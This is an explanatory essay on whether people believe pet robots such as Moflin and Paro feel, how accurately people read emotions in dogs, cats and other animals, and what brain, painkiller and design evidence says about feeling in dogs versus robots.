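When researchers ask adults directly, most deny that robots feel. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told people a story about Drew, whom another character pushes over and calls a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. Participants then rated how much Drew could feel anger, fear, hunger and happiness, from 0 to 3. The 156 adults gave the boy an average of 2.63, the robot 0.34 and the bear 0.29. They thought the robot was much better than the bear at planning, remembering and similar abilities (1.79 against 0.35), but hardly more able to feel.

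The 116 children who heard the same stories, aged 4 to 13, gave the robot 1.75 for feeling, the boy 2.50 and the bear 1.25. Across the research, children became less willing to attribute feeling to robots as they got older. This makes it risky to draw conclusions about adult owners from studies of children, who may treat a robot tenderly because they believe that it feels.

The adults rated the robot and the bear about equally low for feeling, and thought the attacks had hurt the two about equally. But they thought someone who pushed or insulted the robot deserved only a little less punishment than someone who did the same to the boy, with a difference of 0.37 on the same scale. For the bear, the difference was 0.93. People can evidently disapprove of mistreating a robot for reasons other than believing it feels pain. They may think the robot is valuable, or that someone who shoves a robot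 is probably a bully.

None of these adults was judging a robot they lived with. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey with the same limitation, but its questions were specifically about experience, which included perception as well as feeling. In May 2024, the team surveyed 825 American adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 AI researchers. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI systems with such experience already existed, and the median estimate was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers.

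The averages were much higher, at 16 and 12 per cent, because a minority in each group thought it fairly likely. The survey doesn't show how many people would say yes, because respondents gave probabilities. It also covered AI systems of every kind, so someone who answered 30 per cent may have been thinking of a chatbot and been certain that a furry robot feels nothing. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, so people might give higher figures today. The public's median estimate for 2034 was already 30 per cent.

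### People with dementia

Some people mistake a robot for a living creature. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies in which a total of 558 people with dementia spent time with robots, most of them modelled on animals. One person thought a robot dog that didn't interact was "dead, poor old sod". Another thought a robot called Miro, which was switched off, might be sick. A third asked whether a robot cat was injured, because she had never seen it jump or walk.

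When a robot made sounds, some people thought it was hungry or in pain. They asked about feeding a robot cat and letting it out. When the baby robot HIRO cried, one woman said "I can't breastfeed him". Another, who had severe dementia, tried to undress it, apparently to check its diaper. Some people became distressed when a robot cat kept meowing and they couldn't work out what it needed. This behaviour is hard to explain unless they believed, at least for the moment, that the robot needed help.

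Others knew what the robot was. Someone who remarked that a robot cat had two broken legs added, "Good job it's not real!" In interviews for *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility* (Birks, Bodak and colleagues, 2016), three therapists at an Australian care home said that some residents with dementia didn't seem to realise that the seal robot Paro wasn't real. Residents whom the therapists considered more "mentally with-it" were quicker to dismiss the robot. These are the impressions of staff who were keen for the project to succeed, but they fit the idea that dementia makes it harder to correct a first impression.

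The same person's view may also change from one day to the next. Wang and colleagues describe someone who recognised a robot cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others, depending partly on whether it was purring and breathing. In another study, carers said most residents knew a robot animal wasn't real but often changed their minds when it moved.

Staff may also have encouraged the mistake. In five of the 13 studies that described how staff talked about the robot during a session, some staff spoke of it as a living thing. One staff member told a patient that Paro liked him, and in another study the staff treated HIRO like a human baby from the start. A person with memory problems might reasonably believe what a nurse tells them. Most of the evidence comes from what carers and researchers noticed, and they may not be able to tell whether someone holds a false belief about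 the robot or is joking.

It can be hard to tell from people's singing whether they believe a robot feels. One patient sang cheerfully to Paro, asked whether it was a friendly little seal and told it "I love you". While scratching its tummy, the patient also said, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." The patient clearly knew about the batteries, but "not dead yet" could be a joke about them or a remark about a living seal. The therapists interviewed by Birks and colleagues described a bad-tempered man who smiled and sang song after song with Paro, and a group of residents who laughed as they made up words about the robot to an old tune. Neither account shows what the singers thought Paro was. Another resident's way of talking to Paro reminded her daughter of how the resident had spoken to her own children. The resident may have taken Paro for a baby, or may just have fallen back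 into an old habit.

### Pretence, alief and unstable belief

Most adults without dementia say that robots don't feel, yet many treat them tenderly. One explanation is that they are pretending. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer (2023) compare social robots to puppets and to actors in a play. When an actor playing Hamlet is stabbed, the audience may weep for the prince while knowing that the actor is unhurt. In the same way, they argue, a robot dog depicts a dog, and its owner can talk to the depicted dog while knowing that the robot is a machine. Some researchers replied that people often respond to a robot directly, as if it were a real social partner, without first treating it as a depiction.

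If the man who hums to his robot is pretending, he should be able to stop, look for the charging cable and start humming again without feeling that he has contradicted himself. He should also be able to tell a visitor that the robot feels nothing, and to hum to it when it is switched off, as children do with dolls. A squeak from it wouldn't keep him awake worrying.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) introduced the word "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone who walks onto a glass platform high above a canyon may tremble while being sure that it will hold. If alief explains the man's humming, the robot's eyes or squeaks should prompt it, even though he sincerely denies that the robot feels. Learning more about how the robot works should do little to stop him, but he should hum less when the robot is switched off, because there would be less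 to set off the response.

A third possibility is that the man really believes the robot is sleepy while he is humming, but stops believing it by the time he gets to work. His answer should then depend on when someone asks him. While the belief lasts, it should also affect what he does and feels. For example, he might go back to check on the robot or feel guilty about leaving it alone.

The evidence suggests that much of what people do with robots is pretence. Aibo owners said they loved their robots but turned them off for the holidays, much as a reader can put down a novel in the middle of a sad chapter. Darling's experiment also fits this account, because a made-up story changed how people treated the robot. But the preschoolers' behaviour suggests that playing with a robot isn't quite like playing with a doll. They rarely moved Aibo themselves or made sounds for it, and usually waited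 for it to respond. Clark and Fischer could reply that this may still be pretence, since people at a puppet show don't move the puppets either.

Donath's distinction between sewing needles and companion robots counts in favour of alief. Seeing a personality in a needle takes some imagination, but makers design companion robots to seem conscious, so people only have to go along with the impression. Aibo's designers, for instance, had it pause before some of its responses as if it were thinking. A similar impression may have influenced the 13 people who wouldn't switch off a pleading robot and the children who wanted to comfort Robovie but wouldn't say that it could be sad. Pretence could also explain both results, since a person playing along with a character would comfort it.

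Unstable belief best explains how some people with dementia respond to robots. Pretence doesn't account for someone who is distressed because they can't feed a robot cat, and an alief that conflicts with belief doesn't account for someone who says that the cat is real. Wang and colleagues suggest that a robot's sounds and face quickly give people in general the impression that it is alive, which slower reasoning normally corrects. Dementia can weaken this correction, so the impression becomes a belief. If they are right, the quick impression in a person without dementia is much like an alief. They offer this as an interpretation of the studies they reviewed, which weren't designed to test it.

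It is also possible that owners without dementia believe for a moment at bedtime that their robot is sleepy. The surveys couldn't have detected this, because they asked about robots and AI systems in general, while nobody was holding one. Recordings of people with their pets don't help much either, since owners often use the special voice without saying what the animal might be feeling.

Researchers could compare the explanations by recording owners at home with the robot switched on some nights and off on others. If owners hummed just as much to a switched-off Moflin, that would be evidence against alief and for either pretence or humming for their own comfort. If they hummed less, researchers would still have to ask them during the humming whether the robot was sleepy, and ask again the next day whether it had been. Owners who said yes at night and no in the morning would probably have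 believed it for a while, though some might just have kept up the pretence when asked at night.

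## When people read feelings into an animal, how often are they right?

Owners who say that a dog is guilty or a cat is content usually mean it. To find out how often such impressions are right, researchers have asked people to judge animals whose situation or bodily state the researchers already knew, much as one might check a thermometer against known temperatures.

### What counts as being right

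An owner who says "she's frightened" is claiming that the dog is in a state of fright and not, say, excitement, and also that the dog feels something. Nearly all the experiments test only the first claim, and people could pass that test even if the thing they were judging felt nothing. For example, Heider and Simmel's students largely agreed that the cardboard disc in the film was timid or frightened, as the film's makers probably intended.

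To test the first claim, researchers need independent evidence of the animal's emotional state. Whitham and Miller (2024), in *Utilizing vocalizations to gain insight into the affective states of non-human mammals*, describe four kinds of evidence that a call reflects a mammal's emotional state. The call may differ between situations the animal avoids and situations it prefers, or between conditions that harm its chances of survival and conditions that improve them. It may occur alongside other signs of emotion that researchers have already tested. It may also change when a drug or electrical stimulation of the brain alters the animal's emotions. Researchers can also ask people what they felt, but they can't ask a dog, so even if people identified the dog's state correctly every time, the second claim would remain open.

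### The guilty look

Many owners say their dog looks guilty when it has done something wrong. It may turn its head away, flatten its ears, tuck in its tail or slink off. In 2009, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested whether this look depends on what the dog has done. The owners of 14 dogs told them not to eat a treat and then left the room. While they were away, either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter removed it. When the owners came back, Horowitz told them, sometimes falsely, whether their dog had obeyed. Owners scolded dogs they believed had eaten the treat and greeted the others warmly, so some dogs were scolded for something they hadn't done.

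Dogs that had eaten the treat looked no guiltier than dogs that hadn't. Dogs showed more of the guilty look when they were scolded, especially if they had obeyed. The study tested only fourteen dogs, but if the look came from guilt, the dogs that had eaten the treat should have shown it more. The dogs were more likely afraid or trying to appease an angry owner. Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* suggests that dogs may learn the look because it cuts the scolding short.

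A later experiment, which Julie Hecht and two colleagues published in 2012, tested owners more directly. Each dog had a chance to eat forbidden food while alone, and its owner then had to judge from its greeting whether it had eaten any. Hecht writes that owners couldn't tell from the dog's behaviour alone. At home, an owner can usually see the chewed slipper as well, so she may be right about what the dog did but wrong to think she read it in the dog's face.

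These experiments show that a dog's guilty look is poor evidence that it feels guilty. Dogs could still feel guilt without showing it in a way that people recognise. An owner who mistakes fear for guilt may still be right that the dog feels bad.

### Judging the scene instead of the dog

Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne tested how much people rely on what is happening around a dog to judge its emotions. They filmed a dog in situations they thought it would like, such as being offered a treat or its leash, and others they thought it would dislike, such as a mild telling-off or the arrival of a vacuum cleaner. American college students watched the clips online and rated the dog's emotions. According to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*, students who saw the whole scene distinguished the pleasant situations from the unpleasant ones. When the researchers edited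 the clips to show only the dog, the average ratings no longer differed between the two kinds of situation.

In a second experiment, Molinaro and Wynne paired the dog's reaction to one thing with footage of something else. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes two clips in which the dog behaved exactly the same way. Viewers said it was agitated when it seemed to be reacting to a vacuum cleaner, and happy and calm when it seemed to be reacting to a leash. According to Faunalytics, most participants thought they were judging the dog's behaviour.

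The experiments only partly support Molinaro's conclusion that people are "not that good at reading dogs' emotions". Nobody established what the dog felt, and if it behaved much the same way in both kinds of situation, even an expert would have struggled to tell the situations apart without the background. Relying on the scene is also often sensible. Most dogs like going for walks, so a leash is decent evidence that a dog is pleased. But someone who judges by the scene is mostly reporting how she expects dogs to feel in that situation, and she will miss anything unusual about this dog today.

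A woman humming to her dog at bedtime, for example, sees a quiet room and a familiar routine, neither of which would show that the dog has a sore tooth. Her mood may also mislead her. Students in a better mood rated a dog's emotions more positively. If humming cheers her up, as singing apparently does for parents, it could make the dog seem happier to her without affecting the dog. Nobody has tested this with singing, but it would be easy to do.

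Living with dogs doesn't reliably correct such mistakes. In Molinaro and Wynne's first experiment, people with more experience of dogs were less likely to recognise negative states. In *The abilities in dog pain sign recognition*, Gardeweg, Picard and van Herwijnen (2026) gave 530 Dutch-speaking dog owners and 117 people without dogs written descriptions of three dogs, two of which had a painful condition. Owners were slightly more likely than non-owners to suspect pain in the one that was hopping and holding up a leg, but no more likely to suspect it in the other, which followed the adults of the family around, was restless at night and no longer curled up to sleep.

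Gardeweg and colleagues also asked about 17 signs that can indicate pain. Only 43 per cent of owners thought freezing was a likely sign of pain, compared with 58 per cent of people without dogs. The researchers suggest that owners may have learned to see freezing as a sign of stress or fear. That is often correct, but it means that knowing more about dogs may sometimes lead people to the wrong explanation. Owners might notice a change in their own dog that they wouldn't recognise from a written description. But if a dog follows people around in the evening and can't settle, its owner might try to hum it to sleep without realising that it could be in pain.

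### Whines, growls and meows

People do better with some animal sounds, even when they can't see the scene. *Pawsitively sad* (Parsons, LeBeau and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which listeners chose which of six situations a dog's bark came from. In *Dog growls express various contextual and affective content for human listeners*, Faragó, Takács and colleagues (2017) played 40 people growls from dogs that were guarding food, facing a threatening stranger or playing tug-of-war. In *What's in a Meow?*, Prato-Previde, Cannas and colleagues (2020) played meows to 225 people and asked whether the cat was waiting for food, alone in a strange room or having its fur brushed. The researchers chose two meows from each situation, one typical of that situation's recordings and one as different from them as possible.

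| Sound | Possible answers | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog barks | 6 | 40% | 17% |
| Dog growls | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| Typical cat meows | 3 | 33% | 33% |
| Unusual cat meows | 3 | 18% | 33% |

Listeners recognised play growls best, at 81 per cent, and often confused the two hostile kinds, though this may matter little in practice because either is a reason to back off. They rated the play growls as happier and the food-guarding growls as the most aggressive. People rate barks similarly. According to *Communication in Dogs*, a 2018 review, barks from dogs left alone sound more despairing to people, and barks from dogs at play sound happier.

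The meows were much harder. People recognised the typical food meow 40 per cent of the time but the typical meow of a cat left alone only 27 per cent of the time. Computers can sort meows by situation quite accurately, so the difficulty isn't that they are all alike. Cat owners did better than other people, clearly so for brushing and isolation, but having grown up with cats made no difference. Prato-Previde and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people did better than chance only with their own cat. It included just ten owners, but it suggests that people learn the meows of a particular cat more than a language common to all cats. Owning a dog hardly mattered for recognising barks, but owners did better than people without dogs at recognising growls.

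It is easier to hear distress in an animal's call than to judge it correctly. Parsons and colleagues had 561 students rate dog whines and cat meows from −4 (very sad) to +4 (very happy). The whines averaged −1.68, almost the same as human babies' cries (−1.69), while the meows averaged −0.84. Pet owners rated the animal sounds as sadder than other students did, and people who owned only cats gave the meows the saddest ratings. But the recordings came from a website, and nobody knew why the animals had made the sounds. Another 31 people, asked to guess, most often said the animal wanted attention. If that was true, the owners may have been hearing more sadness than there was.

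A sound can also upset listeners even if they learn little from it about the animal. In *The Voice of Emotion across Species*, Scheumann, Hasting and colleagues (2014) therefore distinguished between how a call made people feel and whether they could tell if it came from a pleasant or an unpleasant situation. An owner who can't bear to hear her dog whine might react just as strongly when the dog only wants her to throw the ball.

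Some researchers have checked listeners' answers against stricter evidence than the situation in which a call was recorded. *Age, empathy, familiarity, domestication and call features enhance human perception* (Greenall, Cornu and colleagues, 2022) used calls from horses, pigs, goats, cattle and two wild relatives. The researchers had judged how worked up the animals were from heart rate in the domestic species and from movement in the wild ones. In an online survey, 1,024 people compared pairs of calls from the same animal. Depending on the species, they correctly chose the more worked-up call 49 to 59 per cent of the time, and correctly distinguished pleasant from unpleasant states 33 to 68 per cent of the time. These scores are modest, since picking one of the two calls at random would be right half the time, but participants could also answer "not sure", which counted against them.

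Schwartz and Gouzoules (2022), in *Humans read emotional arousal in monkey vocalizations*, used stress hormones to measure how worked up young macaques were when they made cooing sounds. People picked the more worked-up monkey more often than chance, whether or not they had worked with macaques. Such measurements give a better way to check people's judgments, but they don't show that the animal feels anything. A patient's heart can race during an operation under general anaesthetic, when the patient feels nothing.

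The highest scores come from rat calls that are normally too high-pitched for people to hear. Rats make long calls at about 22 kilohertz when they are afraid, and short, wavering calls at about 50 kilohertz when they are playing or expecting something good. Experiments support this interpretation. For instance, amphetamine can bring on the higher calls, and stimulating brain areas involved in fear mainly brings on the lower ones. In *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations*, Maier, Ishiyama and colleagues (2026) lowered the calls into the range of human hearing and asked people to choose among four emotions, two positive and two negative. They estimated that 19 listeners had an 89 per cent chance of correctly judging whether the emotion was positive or negative.

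Those listeners can't have learned the difference from living near rats. They may have used patterns common to many mammals, such as shorter calls in pleasant situations. But each listener heard only one recording of each kind of call, at three pitches, so the experiment can't show how well people would do with rat calls in general. All 19 were right about the first version they heard and did less well with the later ones.

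Even a familiar sound can mislead. Whitham and Miller note that many mammals purr or make similar sounds when relaxed with others, but that researchers have also recorded these sounds from animals in pain or distress. If a cat purrs while its owner hums, she has some reason to think it is content, and more reason if it is also eating normally and lets her touch it.

### Hebb's chimpanzees

In these experiments, most people judged an animal they had never met from a short recording. *Emotion in Man and Animal*, published by the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1946, describes judgments by people who worked with the animals. For two years, staff at the Yerkes Laboratories in Florida tried to describe their chimpanzees' temperaments without using words for human emotions. They produced a nearly endless list of separate acts in which they could find no order. When they described the same animals as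 shy, friendly or full of hatred, they could tell a newcomer in a few words what to expect, and the newcomer could handle the animals more safely.

A keeper can predict more from hearing that a chimpanzee hates strangers than from reading that it spat twice on Monday and sat still on Tuesday. If he knows it hates strangers, he will keep his hands out of reach even when it is sitting quietly. Hebb thought that people recognise an animal's emotion from how its behaviour over time departs from what is usual for it, so they have to know its past. This may be why cat owners did better with their own cat, and why short clips of an unfamiliar dog may underestimate how well owners can read their own. Knowing the animal isn't always enough, though, since owners in the experiment by Hecht and colleagues couldn't tell whether their own dog had eaten the food.

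Hebb's evidence is also informal. He didn't give some newcomers the emotional descriptions and others the neutral records, then compare how often each group was bitten. The neutral records may have failed because they were badly organised, and a list of the odds of an attack in various situations might have worked as well as the word "hatred". Still, the emotional words helped people who had a strong interest in being right, which is hard to explain if the words had nothing to do with how the chimpanzees behaved.

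Hebb made no claim about the second test. Whatever such words might imply about a chimpanzee's consciousness, he wrote, they gave "an intelligible and practical guide to behavior". Thinking of the sea as angry may likewise help a sailor stay in harbour on dangerous days, though the sea feels nothing. A chimpanzee is far more likely to have feelings than the sea is, but for reasons other than the usefulness of the word.

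### Morgan's canon and its critics

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether to use such words. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. His fox terrier Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony first lift it by accident while looking out through the railings, and only gradually learn to do it without fumbling. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood how the latch worked.

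Morgan's canon applies well to the guilty look. Guilt would require a dog to have some idea of a rule and of having broken it, while fear only requires it to have learned what an angry voice leads to. Fear explains Horowitz's results, so by Morgan's rule we shouldn't bring in guilt. But fear is a feeling too. Under the canon, we prefer the simpler mental state, and Morgan had no doubt that dogs have minds. Later psychologists who cited the canon as a reason to avoid all talk of animal feelings went further than he did.

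The canon also helps prevent only one kind of mistake. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that people can make the opposite mistake too, by ruling out in advance traits that animals may share with us. He named this "anthropodenial" in the 1990s. He thought that when two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar processes are at work in both. If a chimpanzee and a human each console a friend who has lost a fight, anyone who explains the two cases in completely different ways has to suppose that evolution produced the same behaviour twice.

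De Waal is right that denying an animal a feeling needs evidence just as much as asserting one does. His argument is strongest for apes and weaker for dogs, whose ancestors separated from ours much earlier. It doesn't help with a robot dog, which behaves like a dog because engineers copied one. We also can't use it to work out which feeling a familiar-looking expression goes with. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth may look to us as if it is smiling, but it is often frightened or giving way to a stronger animal.

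In the 1980s Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, proposed "critical anthropomorphism" as a way to use both warnings. Researchers using it imagine the animal's situation, drawing on what they know of its senses and way of life, and treat whatever occurs to them as a hypothesis to test. Hognose snakes, for example, roll over and play dead when threatened. If we imagine being such a snake, we might expect it to watch the threat and stay "dead" while it is being watched. In 1988 Burghardt and Harry Greene found that young hognose snakes took longer to recover when a person stared at them than when the person looked away.

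This seems the most sensible of the three positions, because it lets people start from their impressions without trusting them. It doesn't really conflict with Morgan's canon, which is about what to conclude after seeing the results. Horowitz's experiment fits this position well. If the owners' idea about guilt was right, dogs should have looked guiltier after eating the treat, but they didn't.

The woman who hums at bedtime could test her own impression in a similar way. If humming calms her dog, its heart should slow more on nights when she hums than on nights when she sits beside it in silence. Someone watching videos of the dog with the sound off should also be able to tell which nights she hummed. If neither happened, she would have reason to think that the calm she sees is mostly her own. If both happened, the dog probably is calmer when she hums, but that wouldn't show that being calm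 feels like anything to the dog.

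## What is known about feeling in a dog and in a pet robot?

Some evidence on whether a dog feels anything comes from its brain, the effects of painkillers and what animals will give up to get something they want. This evidence doesn't depend on how the dog seems to people. For a robot, we can look at how its makers designed it.

### Brains, painkillers and hard choices

A dog's brain has the same main parts as a human brain, including those most involved in emotion, such as the amygdala and the hypothalamus. Dogs also share much of our brain chemistry, including dopamine, serotonin and the body's own opioids.

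The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that other mammals feel emotions, partly on the evidence of experiments that stimulated deep parts of the brain with a weak current. When surgeons stimulated a region called the periaqueductal grey in conscious patients, some reported intense fear. Rats flee or freeze when researchers stimulate the same region, and they will work to switch the current off. Joseph LeDoux, who has studied threat responses in rats for decades, thinks that these old circuits control freezing and a racing heart, but that felt fear needs further processing in the cortex. Dogs have a cortex too, so his view doesn't rule out fear in dogs, but it does mean that having the older circuits, including the amygdala, isn't enough to show that they feel it.

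Trials of painkillers provide a different kind of evidence. In controlled trials, dogs with arthritis put more weight on an affected leg after taking an anti-inflammatory drug, as measured by a force plate that records how hard each paw presses. Conzemius and Evans (2012) found that owners and vets often reported an improvement in dogs that had received only a placebo, even when the plate showed none. But anti-inflammatory drugs act on the joint, so a dog might limp less without ever having felt pain.

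Seeking out pain relief is stronger evidence that an animal feels pain. Tamara King and colleagues (2009) damaged a nerve in some rats and gave them a painkiller in one of two chambers. The injured rats later preferred that chamber, whereas uninjured rats given the same drug did not, so the drug wasn't simply pleasant. A reflex can't easily explain this, because the rats had to learn which chamber was linked to relief. Danbury and colleagues (2000) found that lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy chickens did, and the lamest ate the most.

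These experiments were not on dogs, and rats are more closely related to us than dogs are, so a trait that only rats and humans shared might have evolved after the dog's ancestors split from theirs. The ancestors of chickens split from those of all mammals much earlier, more than 300 million years ago. If chickens, rats and humans all seek pain relief because they inherited the same capacity, dogs probably inherited it too.

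Animals also weigh very different benefits against each other. Cabanac and Johnson (1983) found that rats with ordinary food in a warm nest would go out into air at −15°C for something tastier. This choice requires comparing taste with cold, and some researchers think pleasure and discomfort make that comparison possible. In *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019) argue more generally that the function of consciousness is to give an animal an overview of its surroundings and its own body, which it needs for complex decisions.

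Peter Cook, Gregory Berns and colleagues (2016) studied the choice between food and an owner's company in 15 dogs that had learned to lie still in a brain scanner. One toy signalled that food was coming, and another that the owner was about to appear and praise them. The researchers measured activity in the caudate, a region that responds to expected rewards in people too. Later, they let each dog choose repeatedly between a bowl of food and its owner. Dogs whose caudate had responded more strongly to the signal for praise chose their owner more often. This shows that many dogs value their owner's company for its own sake, though a brain could assign value to things without feeling anything.

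### The New York Declaration and its critics

In April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. The philosopher Kristin Andrews, who organised it with Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, reproduces the full text in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*. According to the Declaration, there is "strong scientific support" for thinking that birds and nonhuman mammals are conscious. The claim is weaker for all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects and octopuses, which have "at least a realistic possibility" of being conscious. Under the Declaration, people should consider this possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

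The Declaration had 40 initial signatories, and more than 500 people have now signed. We can't work out from these numbers what share of experts agree, because the organisers invited people to sign if they agreed and didn't count those who declined. The Declaration also adds little to the evidence about dogs, because the ten recent findings the organisers picked out were about crows, fish, bees, octopuses and other animals, and none was about a mammal.

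In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, an article for The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau (2024) objects that the evidence shows flexible behaviour, which can occur without experience. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there and avoid obstacles. Decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Lau doesn't think mammals lack experience and would like to believe they probably have it, but thinks "strong" support implies a reliable way to measure experience, which nobody has yet.

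Birch replied to Lau that experience and flexible behaviour may be the same thing in practice, or at least closely tied. A better reply may be that researchers can look for blindsight in animals. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could reach accurately for lights on their blind side, but when they could also signal that there had been no light, they gave that signal for lights on that side. They behaved much like blindsight patients, who say they see nothing, which suggests that the damage had removed something. Conscious sight is the obvious candidate, though a sceptic could say that the monkeys had only lost confidence in a weak signal.

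Hanoch Ben-Yami, a philosopher at Central European University, thinks the Declaration's concept of consciousness is a confusion inherited from Descartes. He also thinks it is obvious that animals have sensations, so no declaration is needed. Most dog owners may agree, but calling it obvious doesn't help settle whether a particular kind of animal, such as a bee, has sensations.

The evidence that dogs have feelings is indirect, but several sources that could have conflicted all support it. Dogs could still feel nothing despite having brain systems for pain relief and reward. That would mean pain relief and reward come with feeling in humans but not in other mammals, and nobody has found a difference between the brains that would explain why.

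### How a stroke becomes a squeak

Engineers wrote the program that controls a pet robot, so in principle we can follow everything that happens between someone touching the robot and the robot making a sound. A Casio patent application, Hasegawa, Kawamura and Urano (2022), *Device Control Apparatus, Device Control Method, and Recording Medium*, describes a furry pet robot that closely matches Moflin. It has the same kinds of sensors and a head that turns and tilts, as Moflin's does in Casio's specifications. It also "grows" over 50 days, as Moflin does in Casio's advertising.

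When someone touches this robot's head, a sensor registers the contact, and the program uses the strength and length of the touch to decide whether it was a stroke or a blow. The program stores the robot's "emotion" as two numbers, X and Y, which both start at 0 and can range from −100 to 100. X runs from anxiety to security, and Y from helplessness to excitement. A stroke on the head adds 10 to X, and a blow subtracts 10.

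The program then uses a random number to choose a response from a table. Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a robot several weeks old that hears a loud sound. It has a 40 per cent chance of making one particular movement and a 20 per cent chance of making each of three others. In one of these, the head dips by 24 degrees, stays still for 0.7 seconds, twists 34 degrees to one side and then the other, and returns to where it began. Meanwhile the speaker plays a bleep. The whole response takes 2.3 seconds.

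The current values of X and Y do not directly affect that choice, but over days they shape what the engineers call the robot's character. The program sets both back to zero at the end of each day. If X reaches its maximum on any of the first 50 days, though, each later stroke on the head adds one point more than before, up to 20. The program treats the extra points as a score for being "happy", and has similar scores for "shy", "active" and "wanted". Each score runs from 0 to 10, which allows 14,641 different characters. *Adorable, Approachable Androids?* reports that Casio now advertises 4 million patterns, so the product may differ from this example or Casio may count differently.

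The application also describes a response to something close to a lullaby. If the microphone picks up a gentle voice calling the robot, the program adds 10 to X and subtracts 10 from Y, which the engineers label "feeling serene". A soft hum might have the same effect. But the robot would probably lie still at bedtime anyway. Moving on the charger could stop the charging, so the charging circuit sends a signal that restricts the robot's motors. The program can also put the robot into a "sleep" mode when the light sensor detects a dark room. An owner who puts the robot on its charger, turns off the lamp and hums would see it settle, and could easily think the humming caused this.

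Paro works in a broadly similar way but learns more from what happens to it. According to *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, it has twelve touch sensors under its fur and three microphones. Wada, Shibata and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses*, explain that a touch changes the level of one or more internal states, which fade with time. One layer of the program uses these levels to choose a basic pattern of behaviour, and another sets details such as its speed. Eight motors move the eyelids, eyes, neck and flippers. According to Stock (2023), in *Pleased to meet you*, the voice comes from recordings of baby harp seals. Paro treats stroking as a reward and beating as a punishment, and links them to what it was doing. If people usually stroke it when it squeals, it should come to squeal more often.

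When makers talk about emotion in such a robot, they mean stored numbers like these. Wada and colleagues write that Paro's internal states can be "named with words indicating emotions", and the Casio engineers call Moflin's "simulated". Casio's marketing is much less careful, and shows customers a map on which Moflin moves between emotions such as "Lonely" and "Joy". The robot would behave in the same way if the engineers had called X "variable 7" instead of "security", but few people would then suspect that X was a feeling.

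Almost all of this information comes from the makers. The account of Paro's program comes from its inventor, Shibata, and dates from 2004, so later versions may differ. A patent application describes one way to build a device, which may not be what the company sells. Outsiders can confirm that Moflin has two motors in its neck and squeaks when stroked, but not how its current software produces the squeak. By contrast, *Bioinspired Stimulus Selection Under Multisensory Overload in Social Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* describes the software design of a research robot pet, so other researchers can examine it.

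### Checking a robot against theories of consciousness

Knowing how a robot works doesn't settle whether it feels anything, because someone could also describe a dog's brain as cells passing signals. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have proposed a way to use such knowledge. In a 2023 report, they drew up a list of 14 features, or indicators, by asking what several scientific theories of consciousness would each require of a machine. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious. They explain the method again in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

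Their report was mainly about AI programs, not furry robots, but it is easy to apply the main ideas to the designs of Moflin and Paro:

| Theory or feature | What to look for | Moflin and Paro, as their makers describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Feedback loops that build up an organised perception | No sign of this |
| Global workspace | Specialised parts that compete for a small shared space, which then sends its contents to all of them | Several sensors feed one program, but they don't compete for a shared space |
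| Higher-order theories | A check on which of the system's own perceptions are reliable | No sign of this |
| Attention schema | A model of the system's own attention, which helps to control it | No sign of this |
| Predictive processing | Perception that works by predicting inputs and correcting errors | No sign of this |
| Agency | Learning from feedback how to pursue goals | Paro, in a very simple form |
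| Embodiment | A model of how the system's own movements change what it senses | Both have bodies, but neither seems to have such a model |

Agency is the only indicator Paro may partly meet, depending on how broadly we read "goals". *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes Butlin and colleagues as counting systems as agents if they "pursue goals through interaction with an environment", and a robot that learns to get stroked arguably does. Moflin's stored numbers change with how it is treated, but it doesn't choose its movements to bring anything about. Having a body isn't enough to meet the last indicator either, since even a washing machine has one.

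A dog would do far better. Its visual cortex has many feedback loops, it learns from rewards, and it chooses between competing goals such as food and company. It is less clear whether dogs can tell how reliable their own perceptions are.

The method assumes that consciousness depends on carrying out the right kind of computation, whatever the system is made of. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) describes this view, called computational functionalism, as a working hypothesis of the 2023 report. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* points out that to know how much an indicator should raise our estimate of the chance that a machine is conscious, we would need to know how often conscious and unconscious machines have it. Nobody can find this out, because there is no machine whose consciousness we can check by other means. This is a serious problem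 when a system has half the indicators, but it matters less for Moflin, which seems to have none.

The low score doesn't prove that Moflin feels nothing, because all of these theories could be wrong. But anyone who thinks it does feel needs some other reason, and the stored numbers don't provide one.

### Does feeling need a living body?

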